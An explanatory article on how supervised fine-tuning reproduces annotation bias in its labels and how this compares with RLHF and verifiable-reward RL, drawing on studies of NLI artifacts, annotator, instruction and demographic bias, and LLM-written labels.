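# How supervised fine-tuning reproduces bias in its labels, and how it compares with RLHF

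## What supervised fine-tuning and RLHF each train a model to do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on a fixed set of prompts, each with one answer the model should learn to produce. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the model's own answers. People compare some of them, a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers of chat assistants usually apply SFT first, then RLHF.

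People supply the labels for both SFT and RLHF, and those labels reflect their habits and mistakes as well as their knowledge. The question is how much of these habits and mistakes a model inherits, and whether it inherits less through RLHF than through SFT. Lambert (2025) holds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF generalises far better across domains than SFT. This claim is about performance on unfamiliar inputs, and a model could perform well on them while still reproducing its labellers' tastes in every response. Writing out the training objectives makes it easier to separate this claim from the claim that a model inherits less bias through RLHF.

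### Labelled pairs and the SFT loss

A pretrained language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining adjusts the model on a huge body of text so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually came next. The resulting model predicts text well but is not yet a useful assistant. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an objective mismatch, because training captures the statistics of language while the user wants a particular task done. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a pretrained model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it answers that the capital is Paris.

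The training material for SFT consists of labelled pairs. A labelled pair is a prompt $x$ together with the one answer $y$ that the model should produce for it, and $y$ is a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the loss grows as the probability falls. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) converts typical losses to probabilities: an average loss of 2.3 per token corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 on the correct token, and 1.8 to about 0.165. The formula is the same as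 in pretraining. The only differences are the data and the usual practice of leaving the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer users' questions rather than imitate them.

This loss conditions each token on the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ of the labeller's answer, so the model never continues from its own text during SFT. The loss also gives every token of the answer equal weight. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that maximum likelihood does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as the choice between two synonyms. Maximum likelihood also rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration in the dataset, including poor ones.

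### The three stages of RLHF

In an early version of the method, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four answers to a prompt. The best-known later version is described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

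They began with SFT, on about 13,000 prompts with answers that labellers had written. Next came the reward model. For about 33,000 prompts the labellers ranked several answers from the models, between four and nine at a time, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. What links that number to human choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

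$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other is chosen about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

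The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' own demonstrations had an average score of zero. A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is right. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often just the better of those shown, and a labeller can rank two wrong answers.

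The last stage is reinforcement learning. It used about 31,000 further prompts, and these carried no human labels at all. The language model writes a complete answer to a prompt (a rollout), the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

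$D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The inner average is over answers $y$ drawn from $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. The reward model is $r_\phi$, whose weights $\phi$ stay fixed during this stage. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's answers. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

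The reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty applies to every token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 where the reference model gave it 0.1, the penalty for that token is $\beta \log 4$, or about $1.4\beta$. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) set $\beta$ at 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, which makes the penalty about 0.07 points of reward.

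Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. An RLHF model of this kind starts as an SFT model and is penalized for departing from it. It therefore begins with whatever SFT learned from its labelled pairs, and training favors removing any of this only when the gain in reward outweighs the added penalty. Most experiments described as comparing SFT with RLHF compare SFT alone with SFT followed by RLHF.

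Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same objective as RLHF but trains the model with a classification loss on a fixed set of comparisons. It does not use a separate reward model or sample answers during training.

### RL with a checker instead of a reward model

Much recent reinforcement learning on language models uses no human preferences. *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in 2024 for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function compares the result of a mathematics problem with a stored answer, or runs a set of tests on code. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the same objective as the one above, including the KL penalty, except that the reward is either 0 or 1.

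Because the formulas are similar, it is easy to misapply a result about one method to the other, but the methods differ in the source of the reward, which matters for inherited bias. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that RLVR removes reward-model training and, with it, the subjectivity of pairwise preferences. People still write the answer key or the tests and may make mistakes, but the key and tests determine only whether an answer is right and don't affect its tone or length. RLVR also suits a narrower range of tasks. According to *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), rule-based rewards do not scale to complex tasks. No program can check the quality of a letter of condolence, for example.

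### One prompt, three answers

Take the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" and suppose, for simplicity, that a model ever gives only three answers to it:

- A: "No. 91 is 7 times 13."
- B: "Great question! No, 91 is not prime, because it is 7 times 13."
- C: "Yes, 91 is prime."

Suppose also that the labeller who wrote the SFT answer happened to write B, and that the labellers who compared answers liked a friendly opening. The numbers below are invented, except those in the last two columns, which follow from the others.

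| Answer | Probability at the start | SFT receives | RLHF reward | RLVR reward | RLHF optimum, β = 1 | RLVR optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | nothing | 1 | 1 | 46% | 62% |
| B | 20% | the target | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| C | 30% | nothing | −1 | 0 | 4% | 14% |

SFT trains only on B. The loss has no term for A, the correct short answer, or C, the false one, so both lose probability only because B gains it. Training on just the prompt and B for long enough would push the probability of B, including its "Great question!", towards 100%. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SFT can be rewritten as a special case of reinforcement learning in which a sampled answer earns a reward only if it matches the target word for word, so A and C would both earn nothing.

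In RLHF the model produces the answers itself and receives a score for each, so C counts as bad and A as fairly good. The last columns come from a result that Rafailov and colleagues use in deriving DPO. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Real training only approximates this policy, but the formula shows which answers training makes more or less likely. The false answer nearly disappears, and B overtakes A only because the labellers liked its opening. With $\beta$ at 5 the penalty would keep the model near its starting point (53%, 26% and 21%), and with $\beta$ at 0.1 B would have more than 99.9% of the probability.

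The checker in RLVR gives A and B the same reward, so training makes both more likely at the expense of C and keeps the ratio of A to B at 5 to 2. RLVR therefore preserves any preference for friendly openings that the model learned in SFT, but does not strengthen it.

Reinforcement learning can also reward only answers that the model produces. If B had never appeared among the rollouts, no score could have made it more likely, whereas SFT can teach an answer that the model would never have written on its own.

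### Whose answers, and which inputs

Answers sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data, and answers from any other source, such as a human writer or another model, are called off-policy. Rollouts in RLHF and RLVR are on-policy, and the labelled pairs in supervised fine-tuning are usually off-policy. People use "on-policy" more loosely for the comparisons that train a reward model. Lambert notes that, strictly, on-policy data must come from the latest version of the policy at each update, but people who collect preferences accept answers from the current family of models. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from the SFT models, and only some came from models trained with PPO.

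SFT can use on-policy data as well as off-policy data. In rejection sampling, for example, developers generate answers from their model, score them, and run ordinary SFT on the best. If RLHF does turn out to generalise better than SFT, the cause might be the scores or the use of the model's own answers, and methods like rejection sampling help to separate the two.

Researchers can test a model on in-distribution inputs, which come from the same source as the training data, or on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different one. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise posts from the forum site Reddit, then tested them on other Reddit posts (in-distribution) and on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* (OOD). The generalisation gap is a model's in-distribution performance minus its OOD performance. It should be read alongside the scores themselves, because a model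 with a smaller gap can still be worse on both tests. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 50% has a gap of 10 points, while a better model that falls from 80% to 65% has a gap of 15.

RLHF adds its own distribution shift, which arises during training even if the prompts never change. The reward model is trained on answers written by earlier models. As the policy changes, its rollouts become less like those answers, so the reward model's scores become extrapolations. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats this shift as a source of error in RLHF, separate from the error caused by using a limited number of prompts and rollouts. SFT has no equivalent shift because its targets stay the same throughout training.

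## How bias gets into labelled data

The targets of SFT stay fixed, so any regularity in how people produced them stays in the data. Annotation bias is a systematic pattern in labels that comes from how people or models produced them rather than from the task. Much of the random error from occasional wrong labels averages out over a large dataset, but a labeller who writes "not" whenever the task calls for a false sentence adds a rule that a model can learn. Most measurements of annotation bias come from classification and multiple-choice datasets, because researchers can easily count how often a word appears with each of a few labels.

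### Writing habits

Much of this research uses natural language inference (NLI). A model receives one sentence, the premise, and must decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). Paid crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for two large NLI datasets, SNLI and the more varied MultiNLI (MNLI). Each worker received a premise, such as a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI in which the premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker's entailed hypothesis was "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral one was that the woman sells her sticks to support her family, and the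 contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

All three labels are correct, but someone could guess them without reading the premise. The entailed sentence is vague enough that it is likely to be true, the neutral one adds a motive, and the contradiction contains "not".

To find out how often such guesses succeed, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MNLI test sets. If the hypotheses held no clues to the label, it could do no better than always choosing the most common one, which scores 34.3% on SNLI and 35.4% and 35.2% on the MNLI sets.

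An annotation artifact is a surface cue that predicts the label because of how annotators wrote the examples. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI often contain generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors", which workers probably used to replace specific ones such as "dog" and "beach". Neutral hypotheses tend to contain modifiers ("tall", "sad"), superlatives and reasons that begin with "because". Contradictions tend to contain "nobody", "no" and "never", and also "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photo. Length is also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer, perhaps because workers wrote many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

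Later work found the same patterns. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examined data in which every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labelled a contradiction. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) again predicted SNLI and MNLI labels from surface features better than chance, and notes that Poliak and colleagues had extended the 2018 finding to ten NLI datasets.

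Full NLI models, which receive the premise, also seem to rely on these clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The second group may also be harder for other reasons, so reliance on these clues may not explain the whole difference.

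Artifacts are also hard to remove. No single cue word is very frequent, so the classifier relies on many small regularities. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then predicts the other two labels. Some cues also reflect real knowledge, since a sentence about a dog does entail one about an animal. The individual examples are fine, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, and the problem is their distribution.

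### Individual annotators

Many workers share the habits above, but a dataset can also carry the habits of individual workers. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied this annotator bias in three datasets with records of who wrote each example: MNLI, OpenBookQA (multiple-choice questions based on science facts) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). They fine-tuned the pretrained model BERT-base in every experiment.

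| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Annotators | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Accuracy without annotator ID | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with annotator ID | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| F1 for recognising the most productive annotators | 0.80 for the top one | 0.76 to 0.91 | below 0.5 |
| Change in accuracy on five unseen annotators (points) | −12.4 to −23.3 | +6.5 to −9.5 | +2.5 to −4.6 |

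The first experiment added the annotator's ID to the input, which would help only if it mattered who wrote a question. Accuracy rose on all three datasets. The gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance (p about 0.12), but the other two gains were statistically significant.

Models in ordinary use aren't given annotator IDs, so the second experiment tested whether a model could identify the annotator from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to label each example with one of the five most productive annotators or as "other". The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed and false identifications and equal 1 when there are none. The model identified the main CommonsenseQA annotators well, as it did the annotator who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but it did poorly on MNLI.

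They then tested the model on examples from annotators whose work was absent from training. For each dataset they held out five groups of five less productive annotators, and compared accuracy on each group's examples with accuracy on a random test set of the same size. The OpenBookQA test sets held only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy fell for all five groups, by as much as 23 points. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

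A drop in accuracy on new annotators' examples could also mean that those annotators wrote harder questions. To separate difficulty from bias, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that person's examples into the training set, keeping its size constant. These examples should change accuracy little if the questions were just hard, but raise it if the model had not been trained on that person's way of writing. Accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for the top annotators of OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and barely changed on MNLI.

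The evidence for annotator bias is strong on OpenBookQA, fairly good on CommonsenseQA and weak on MNLI. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI is more robust because it is much larger and depends less on a few prolific writers. Small groups can also write the demonstrations for chat models. If InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors had shared its 13,000 SFT prompts equally, each would have written about 325 answers, compared with an average of about 65 per annotator in OpenBookQA and about 1,060 in MNLI.

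These results also make in-distribution test scores harder to interpret. When developers split a dataset at random, the training and test examples come from the same annotators, so a model that has learned their habits scores well on both. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on examples from annotators who wrote none of the training examples.

### Task instructions

Some of the workers' habits may have come from the instructions they were given. SNLI's guidelines used the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence. Both "animals" and "outdoors" correspond to strong entailment cues in the finished dataset. The sample neutral sentence added a purpose, "to catch a stick", as many of the workers' neutral sentences do.

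Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this instruction bias in 14 language-understanding benchmarks, most of them for question answering. They identified the most common word pattern in each set of instruction examples and counted how often it appeared in the data workers wrote. On average, 72.7% of the instruction examples followed that pattern, as did about 60% of the collected data. In one part of MC-TACO, a benchmark on common sense about time, all three instruction examples contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

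Parmar and colleagues tested whether "how long" is just the natural way to ask about duration or whether the examples in the instructions encourage it. They asked graduate students to write questions from the instructions of two benchmarks, with or without the examples. With examples, 68% of the duration questions followed the dominant pattern, compared with 38% without. For Quoref, a benchmark about which words refer to the same thing, the shares were 32% with examples and 8% without. Only ten people took part, so these figures are rough. Part of the pattern does seem to come from the task, since many duration questions followed it even without examples.

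Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on examples that followed the dominant pattern. They tested two sizes of the language model T5 on six of the benchmarks. The smaller model's average F1 score was 52.6 on test questions with the pattern and 44.0 on the rest, while the larger model scored 54.5 and 50.0. The largest gap was with a different model on DROP, a benchmark for reasoning about numbers, where it scored 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on those without. After training on all of DROP, the model scored 78.9 on the questions without the pattern, so they had not been too hard for it.

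### Annotators' mental shortcuts

Annotators also take shortcuts to save effort. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 crowd workers to write difficult four-option questions about Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225. The researchers logged keystrokes and working time, and looked for signs of shortcuts: working fast, writing little, entering the correct option first, taking the answer from the passage's first or last sentence, reusing one's own wording, and copying from the passage.

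None of these signs proves that a person took a shortcut. To check them, Malaviya and colleagues gave 49 of the annotators versions of the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles that measures how much people rely on quick, intuitive answers. The scores correlated moderately with the signs of shortcuts, and most strongly with a measure that combined them.

The shortcuts left clues to the correct answers. A model that received no passage answered 42.4% of questions correctly, and one that received no question answered 59.5% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Such models did better on questions from the annotators who showed the most signs of shortcuts. Malaviya and colleagues also trained models on questions from the one-third of annotators who scored highest on a combined measure of these signs, and tested them on the other annotators' questions. Accuracy was 83.4%, compared with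 86.9% after training on the same number of questions from randomly chosen annotators. Some of this difference may come from the test questions, because annotators who took fewer shortcuts more often wrote questions that required reasoning across several sentences.

Passage length and the number of questions a person had already written did not predict who took shortcuts. People who took shortcuts also more often wrote invalid questions, so in this case annotation bias and plain error came from the same people.

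### Demographic groups

In toxicity datasets, annotators judge text written by others, and their judgements vary with their background. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021) studied Wikipedia comments, each labelled by about ten annotators. On comments that both groups had judged, native English speakers chose "toxic" 16.93% of the time and non-native speakers 11.80%. Women chose it more often than men (16.37% against 12.06%), and people over 30 more often than younger people (15.08% against 12.51%).

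Annotators without a bachelor's degree also used the label more often, but education had no significant effect when Liu and colleagues analysed the attributes together. Age had a significant effect in all three of their datasets, and gender and language had significant effects on at least some measures in each.

Group differences matter most when they disadvantage the people whose speech the annotators are judging. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used the words in each tweet to estimate the probability that it was in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans though not unique to them. In one widely used dataset, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on that dataset flagged 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive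 tweets in white-aligned English. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found that, for all five, the classifiers predicted higher rates of abuse for tweets in AAE.

A correlation between African American English (AAE) and offensive labels doesn't show that the annotators were biased, because the AAE tweets in the dataset might have been more offensive, especially since its creators had found tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech database. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text, a second was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. They rated whether a tweet could offend anyone, with 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. AAE tweets averaged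 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in each of the others.

The words were the same for all three groups, so the difference came from the annotation procedure. That doesn't make 0.44 the right score. About three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues note that a wish not to seem prejudiced could have affected the answers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports a 2022 experiment in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

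### Labels written by language models

Developers now often use language models to write or label training data, and this data can contain artifacts even though no tired or hurried worker produced it. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received, and had each model write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with the human data. A BERT-based classifier reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the model-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI.

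The models' hypotheses also contained some of the same clues to the label as the workers'. Proebsting and Poliak tested classifiers trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses and found that they were more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own. A simple word-based classifier (naive Bayes) had an accuracy of 0.82 on GPT-4's and 0.64 on SNLI's, and the BERT classifier had 0.88 and 0.72.

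One reason is that models repeat phrases. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. It wrote about 44,500 contradictions, so the phrase could appear in more than a fifth of them. Some other give-away words, such as "Someone" in Llama's neutral hypotheses, came from the example in the prompt. This resembles instruction bias in human annotators.

Label errors cannot explain these results. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. A dataset can therefore have more accurate labels than another and still have stronger artifacts. The three models date from 2023, and newer ones may repeat themselves less.

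Language models also show biases when they label existing text. Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025), in *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, combined four models with five prompts to make 20 automatic annotators, and compared their labels for 2,459 YouTube comments with those of human coders. Most of the 20 matched the human label about 85% of the time when judging whether a comment was rational. If their errors had been independent, all 20 would have matched it on about 4% of comments ($0.85^{20}$), but they did so on about 20%. On many of the other comments, they agreed with each other more than with the coders. A second model added as a check may therefore repeat the first model's error instead of correcting it.

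In the human labels, rational comments were about equally common under satirical and ordinary news videos, but all 20 automatic annotators found relatively more of them under satire. Picking the most accurate model did not solve this problem, because the annotators with higher F1 scores for rationality tended to be further from the human result on this comparison.

The direction of the bias varies between models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models on six tasks and found that some avoided harmful labels while others applied them too often. All the models tested on political stance moved strong positions towards neutral. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that two older models, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, label too little text as abusive, and that models differ in political leaning when they label media bias. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla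 Annotators?* (2026) found that small changes to the wording of the instructions also had a strong effect on the labels.

### Disagreement without error

Calling a label biased requires some idea of the unbiased label, which is easy enough to establish for a question about a science fact but harder for toxicity. Liu and colleagues had no independent record of which comments were toxic, so they measured each annotator's bias by treating the majority vote as the truth. By that standard, a minority that consistently reads a comment differently is wrong by definition.

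The gap between native and non-native speakers' toxicity labels could have at least two causes. Non-native speakers may miss some insults, an error that better English could correct. Or the two groups may understand the words equally well but disagree about what counts as toxic. The rates alone don't show which explanation is right, and only the first would make one group's labels less accurate.

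*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) avoids a universal standard by measuring error against the judgement of a particular group. If annotator $A$ estimates how group $g$ would judge an item $x$, the estimate is

$$\hat f_A(x,g) = f^*(x,g) + b_{\text{repr},A}(x,g) + b_{\text{proc},A}(x,g) + \varepsilon_A(x,g)$$

Here $f^*(x,g)$ is the group's actual judgement. The representation bias $b_{\text{repr},A}$ is the error from the annotator's mistaken beliefs about who belongs to the group and what they think. The processing bias $b_{\text{proc},A}$ arises when the annotator turns those beliefs into a rating, and $\varepsilon_A$ is random noise. Two groups can have different values of $f^*$ for the same item without either being wrong, and the formula does not determine which group's judgement a dataset should record.

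The experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests two ways to find out how much disagreement between annotators is legitimate. The first is to give annotators more context. If labels change when people learn a tweet's dialect, some of the original annotators lacked information that affected their ratings. The second is to ask a more precise question. Sap and colleagues asked separately whether a tweet offended the worker and whether it could offend anyone, and workers said yes to the second question much more often. Two people may therefore disagree about whether a tweet is "offensive" only because they interpreted the question differently.

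Even in natural language inference (NLI), the right label can depend on convention. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the SNLI dataset labels "There are two women in the living room" a contradiction. That is correct if both sentences describe the same scene, but both could be true if they describe different scenes. A reader who rejects the label may be following a different convention rather than making a mistake.

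Supervised fine-tuning preserves little of the disagreement between annotators, because a labelled pair contains only one answer. Suppose ten people judge a comment and six of them call it toxic. If the developer keeps the majority label, the model receives the same training target as if all ten had agreed. Developers also have to choose whose judgement to record in the comparisons used for RLHF.

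## Why the training loss reproduces bias

SFT tends not to filter out annotation bias, because its loss measures only how much probability the model gives to the recorded answers. A labeller's habits therefore affect the loss in the same way as the labeller's knowledge. A model can still end up more accurate than its labels, depending on the kind of errors they contain and on what it learned in pretraining.

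### The model with the lowest loss

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of the time that the labelling process gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. This distribution describes the labels as people actually write them, mistakes and habits included. For one labelled pair the SFT loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. The average over all the pairs that the process could produce is

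$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over the labellers' answers. It depends only on how varied those answers are, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is zero when the model's probabilities equal $p(y \mid x)$ and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the labellers do.

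The correct answer does not appear in this formula. Suppose again that six of ten people call a comment toxic. The best-fitting model gives "toxic" a probability of 60% if the developer keeps all ten labels as separate pairs, and 100% if the developer keeps only the majority label. Neither number depends on whether the comment really is toxic. The model learns style in the same way, so if workers put "not" in half of the contradictions they write, the best-fitting model does so half of the time too. The reward model in RLHF also learns by maximising the probability of human choices, so its loss is also lowest when it matches the labellers' actual preferences.

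This result assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to match the labels, and training that reaches the minimum of the loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) likewise concludes that a model trained on another model's labels should imitate that model perfectly, given infinite data. Real SFT starts from a pretrained model and makes few passes over limited data, so the trained model may be some way from the minimum.

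### Random and systematic errors

A model that matches the labellers exactly can still be more accurate than they are. Suppose a task has two possible answers and labellers get 20% of the labels wrong at random, whatever the prompt. The best-fitting model gives the right answer a probability of 80% on every prompt. It is always right if it outputs its most probable answer, but wrong 20% of the time if it samples answers according to their probabilities.

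Now suppose that labellers misread every prompt with a double negative, that these prompts make up 20% of the data, and that all the other labels are right. The labels are again 80% accurate, but the best-fitting model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100% on every one of these prompts, and more data from the same labellers would not help.

| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
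| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the model's most probable answer | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy of an answer sampled from the model | 80% | 80% |
| Score of the most probable answer on a test set with the same kind of errors | 80% | 100% |

The last row shows why an ordinary test can mislead. If the same people label the test set, the model that learned their systematic error gets a perfect score, while the model that is always right is marked wrong on a fifth of the questions.

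Many real biases lie between these extremes. If labellers mislabel 30% of the prompts that share some feature, the most probable answer is still right on all of them. If they mislabel 60%, the most probable answer is wrong on all of them, so a model that always gives its most probable answer is wrong more often than the labellers were.

Burns and colleagues compared the effects of systematic and random label errors by training simple classifiers on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Each classifier took a language model's internal representation of a question as input. The supervisors used only some of the features in it, while the student used all of them and could therefore reproduce any supervisor's decisions. Students trained on a supervisor's labels were hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then took the correct labels and flipped some at random until they were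 only as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels. When the researchers added random flips to one supervisor's labels, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy came close to the supervisor's original accuracy.

### What a cue is worth

Most artifacts make a label more likely without guaranteeing it. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) found that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" in NLI data were labeled "contradiction". A simplified version of this case shows how such a cue affects the loss.

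Suppose that there are two equally common labels, and that a cue goes with one of them 85% of the time in training. A model that relies on the cue, and knows nothing else, gives that label a probability of 0.85. Its average loss on examples with the cue is

$$-0.85 \ln 0.85 - 0.15 \ln 0.15 \approx 0.423 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one. A model that ignores the cue gives each label a probability of 0.5 and has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. Using the cue therefore saves 0.270 nats per example. The saving depends on the cue continuing to predict the label:

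| How often the cue goes with the same label as in training | Loss with the cue | Loss without it | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (as in training) | 0.423 | 0.693 | 85% |
| 50% (no information) | 1.030 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 15% (reversed) | 1.637 | 0.693 | 15% |

Where the cue carries no information, both models are right half of the time, but the one that uses the cue has the higher loss because it is confident when it is wrong. It has the lower loss when the cue is right more than about 69% of the time. Neither the training loss nor an in-distribution test, where the cue is still right 85% of the time, gives a developer any reason to reject the model that uses the cue.

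### The shortcut argument

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training distribution but is not the intended rule. The argument that SFT produces shortcuts has three premises: a cue predicts the label in the training data, using any cue that predicts the label lowers the loss, and the cue is easier to learn than the task. If all three hold, a model should learn the cue first, and learning the task afterwards may lower the loss little further.

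The success of hypothesis-only classifiers supports the first premise for crowdsourced NLI data. To find the cues behind this success, Liu, Zheng and colleagues searched for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that appeared in at least 50 hypotheses and predicted a label. A classifier that used only these patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, nearly as much as one that used the whole hypothesis. The patterns were weaker in MNLI, so the strength of this premise varies by dataset.

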